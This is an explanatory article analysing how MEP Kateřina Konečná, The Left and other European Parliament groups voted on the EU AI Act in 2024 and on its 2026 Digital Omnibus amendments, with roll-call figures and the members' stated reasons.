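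The Omnibus attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and to the extra costs companies would face without them. Konečná could fairly cite the costs as evidence for her point about profit. The late standards better support her other complaint, that the EU had been in such a hurry to pass the first law of its kind that it wasn't ready to apply it.

The amendments also narrowed the rules on product safety. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. Machinery will mostly fall under its own legislation, and the Commission has to add comparable AI requirements to that legislation by August 2028.

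But the EU also added bans. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Companies can also break this ban with a general image generator if it predictably produces such material and they haven't taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

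## How did she vote, and did The Left agree with her?

Konečná voted against the AI Act on 13 March 2024, as did 20 of the other 28 members of The Left who took part. The group's public statements used much the same arguments as hers. But Konečná found nothing in the law to praise, while Cornelia Ernst, the group's other negotiator, thought parts of it were good.

### The Left's 21 votes against

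The European Parliament's roll call lists every vote by name, and HowTheyVote.eu adds up the totals for each group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 153 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 129 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Renew Europe (liberals) | 80 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Greens/EFA | 58 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 38 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
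| Identity and Democracy | 41 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Non-attached | 20 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 523 | 46 | 49 | 87 |

The Left was the only group with a majority against the law. Without its votes, only 25 members would have opposed it.

The 21 came from seven countries. Five were French, from La France Insoumise's 2019 list, and five were Spanish, from the list led by Podemos. Portugal's Left Bloc and Communist Party had two each. Three Irish members, Clare Daly, Mick Wallace and Luke Flanagan, also voted against, as did Marc Botenga of the Workers' Party of Belgium. Konečná was the group's only Czech member.

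In the German party Die Linke, Ernst and Martin Schirdewan voted against, Martina Michels and Helmut Scholz abstained, and Özlem Demirel did not vote. The Left's co-presidents, Schirdewan and Manon Aubry of La France Insoumise, both voted against, as Konečná did.

Demirel may have chosen not to vote on the AI Act. She voted on the Media Freedom Act just before it and on the next item just after, as did two Greek members, Konstantinos Arvanitis and Stelios Kouloglou. Members can have a correction or a voting intention added to the record afterwards, and Demirel did this for the Media Freedom Act but not for the AI Act.

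The four who voted for the law were Malin Björk of Sweden's Left Party, Anja Hazekamp of the Dutch Party for the Animals, Nikolaj Villumsen of Denmark's Red-Green Alliance and Emmanuel Maurel, a French socialist. Besides the two Germans, the abstainers were Chris MacManus of Ireland's Sinn Féin and Dimitrios Papadimoulis of Greece. None of these eight spoke in the debate, so we can only guess at their reasons. They may have seen the same good and bad points as Ernst and weighed them differently.

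The Left's vote on the Media Freedom Act suggests that the group's result on the AI Act was not just a habit of voting against EU laws. The group voted for the Media Freedom Act by 21 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Ten of the members who opposed the AI Act had just voted for the Media Freedom Act, although one of them, Ernst, later stated that she had meant to abstain.

Konečná and the Portuguese communists Sandra Pereira and João Pimenta Lopes were the only three members of The Left who voted against both laws. Two Greek communists who belonged to no group did the same. Konečná's vote on the AI Act was typical of The Left, though her previous vote had been unusual within the group.

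### Ernst's mixed verdict

In the debate of 12 March, Konečná spoke for the group and Ernst in her own name. Ernst called AI both a curse and a blessing, and said such an innovation was magnificent only if it benefited everyone, including the least influential.

She then welcomed the EU's lead on better protection for people at work, but objected that "a long list of exceptions" hollowed out Parliament's ban on live facial recognition in public spaces. She thought it just as bad that the law did not ban certain uses of AI in migration and border control. She said that good regulation needed clear bans and that this law had too few.

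Her point about migration is missing from Konečná's speech. The left and right of the chamber disagreed on it, so it was not just something the drafters had overlooked. Jean-Lin Lacapelle, who spoke for Identity and Democracy and voted for the law, welcomed the rejection of what he called the left's "scandalous" proposals, including a ban on using AI to predict irregular border crossings.

The Left's *Strasbourg Focus* (2024), a press briefing for that week's session, put Ernst's name next to the AI Act and Konečná's next to a law on the size and weight of lorries. Its item on AI makes the same case as Ernst's speech. It also criticises the law for treating emotion recognition, which it calls "mumbo jumbo like polygraphs", and predictive policing as high-risk instead of banning them. The law does, however, ban emotion recognition at work and in schools, along with some predictions of crime.

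Ernst and Konečná also differed about the EU's ambition to be first. Konečná mocked it and would rather the EU had come second. Ernst seems to have shared it, but she complained that the law fell short. The briefing describes the Act as a missed opportunity to set global standards, and Ernst said in the chamber that the Act was not enough for the EU to be taken seriously as a pioneer.

Still, with only one vote on the whole text, both of them chose to reject it.

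Pereira, who spoke near the end of the debate, was closer to Konečná. She agreed that AI needed clear limits but said that the law's many exceptions legitimised a set of practices. In a society driven by profit, she argued, companies would use AI to exploit workers more. Konečná also thought profit had won, but Pereira identified workers as the losers. She wanted shorter working hours, higher wages and earlier retirement to accompany the technology, which went far beyond what a law on AI products could have contained.

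### What the group said

The Left also criticised the law as a group. According to a news report on Nordot, the group said that the EU had rushed the regulation and that the law "prioritizes the interests of Big Tech over citizens' safety". Haste and profit were also the two main themes of Konečná's speech, so she used the group's speaking time to express a view it shared.

The group said the law needed "profound improvements" and gave the example that companies would assess for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. That is a fair description of the exemption in Article 6(3), though it leaves out the rule that systems which profile people are always high-risk.

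The same report quotes Konečná objecting to a clause she had not mentioned in the chamber, which allowed companies to test AI systems in real-world settings, "such as on our streets or online", under certain conditions. She said this put the interests of the "mega-rich" ahead of people's safety. The clause is the most specific evidence she is known to have given for her claim about profit and safety.

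The conditions are stricter than her comment suggests. Under Article 60 of the law as adopted in 2024, a company that wants to test a high-risk system from the Annex III list outside a supervised "sandbox" must submit a plan to the authorities. The test can normally last no more than six months and can be extended once for the same length of time. The people involved must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

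Her worry about the streets is more justified where the police are involved. Law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, as it probably would with a camera pointed at a crowd. The test must not harm the people it covers, and their data must be deleted afterwards, but they may never find out that they took part.

The Left's podcast episode *The EU's AI Act*, with Ernst and Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, blames companies more strongly. According to its description, the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft descended on Brussels when Parliament tried to rein them in, and the result was "a rush job" that put profits over people.

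Konečná had blamed the rush on Ursula von der Leyen's wish to make history. That is a more plausible explanation than lobbying, since companies that face new rules usually gain from delay, though lobbying could explain why some of the duties are light.

### The Pirates

Six Greens/EFA members voted against: two French members, Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême, and four Pirates, Patrick Breyer of Germany and the Czechs Markéta Gregorová, Marcel Kolaja and Mikuláš Peksa. Pirate parties campaign mainly for privacy and digital rights. The Czech Pirates cast three of the five Czech votes against, so Konečná was less alone among Czech members than her party's isolation might suggest. Eleven Czech members voted for the law and four abstained.

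The Pirates objected above all to biometric surveillance. In Patrick Breyer's *Pirates*, a press release issued for the vote, Kolaja said that the national governments had inserted a section that in effect created a legal framework for "widespread snooping" with biometric cameras. He said the law should have banned such a tool but instead "explicitly legalises it".

Kolaja made almost the same complaint as Konečná, but he blamed the governments, which she did not mention. He also saw some good in the law, which treats software that watches students during online exams as high-risk. He had negotiated rules for this software, which might mistake noise in a dormitory corridor for cheating. He concluded that the negatives outweighed the positives, which makes his reasoning closer to Ernst's than to Konečná's.

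Breyer gave a more detailed argument in the European Pirates' statement on the February committee vote, *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act* (2024). He said more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the crimes listed in the Act. Since police may use live facial recognition to look for these people, who could be almost anywhere, he thought governments could justify permanently scanning any public space.

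This overstates what the law allows. Each authorisation must limit the time and place of a search, and a judge should not approve a search at a particular station merely because the person sought could be anywhere. But Breyer had identified a weakness. There will always be more suspects, so police could keep applying for new authorisations, and the result would depend on how often judges refused.

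Many politicians who had wanted a complete ban on biometric mass surveillance still voted for the law. While Parliament was working on its position, ten of its members hosted a meeting on the subject with 20 civil society groups. According to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, the meeting ended with several commitments not to accept a trilogue deal without a ban.

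Brando Benifei, Petar Vitanov, Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky, who all spoke at the meeting, voted for the final text. So did two other speakers, Birgit Sippel, a German social democrat, and Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal. Svenja Hahn, who also spoke, abstained. Breyer, who chaired the meeting, voted against, as did Ernst, whose message he had read out. Those who voted for the law could reply that it did contain a ban, but the ban was less strict than the one the speakers had called for.

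### Opponents on the right

At least ten members on the right voted against the law: eight from the ECR, one from the European People's Party, and Ivan David from Identity and Democracy. David was the fifth Czech to oppose the law and the only member of his group to do so. He did not speak in the debate.

Critics on the right tended to object to too much regulation, or to the EU doing the regulating. Markus Buchheit of the Alternative for Germany said his party supported rules on AI in principle but thought it best to leave them to individual countries, according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024). Konečná took almost the opposite position, wanting stricter rules for the whole EU. But Buchheit abstained, so his statement is only weak evidence of why others on the right voted against the Act.

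The right's main speakers did not oppose the law either. Kosma Złotowski, who spoke for the ECR, voted for it and was pleased that it exempted research and development and put fewer burdens on small and medium-sized firms.

At least one right-wing opponent of the law had shared the left's concern about surveillance. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member who followed the bill for the ECR in the civil liberties committee, was in the audience at the meeting on biometric surveillance and supported an ambitious ban. He may have voted against the law for that reason, because of the burden on business, or for both reasons.

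### Konečná's other votes on AI

It is unclear how Konečná voted when the two lead committees approved the deal on 13 February 2024. Eight members voted against it. Kolaja and Breyer, who sat on one committee each, had announced their opposition and were probably among them. Konečná probably voted against it too, since she had opposed the committees' own draft in May 2023 and rejected the final text in March 2024.

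She kept her seat in the June 2024 election as a candidate of the coalition Stačilo! ("Enough!"). A Czech news agency report on European Newsroom said afterwards that she did not want to support von der Leyen for a second term. This was consistent with her speech on the AI Act, in which she had hoped for a different kind of Commission president.

Konečná no longer sits with The Left, and European Parliament data up to June 2026 show no shadow rapporteur role for her in the current term. She is not known to have made any further statement on the AI Act.

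On 16 June 2026, Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Left again opposed the text, by 31 votes to 8 with 2 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

Konečná did not join her former group this time, because no Czech member voted against the Omnibus. Of the Czech members, 17 voted for it, 2 abstained and 2 did not vote. A vote in favour would not prove that she had changed her mind about the Act, because the Omnibus both delayed the rules on high-risk systems and banned AI tools for making child sexual abuse material.
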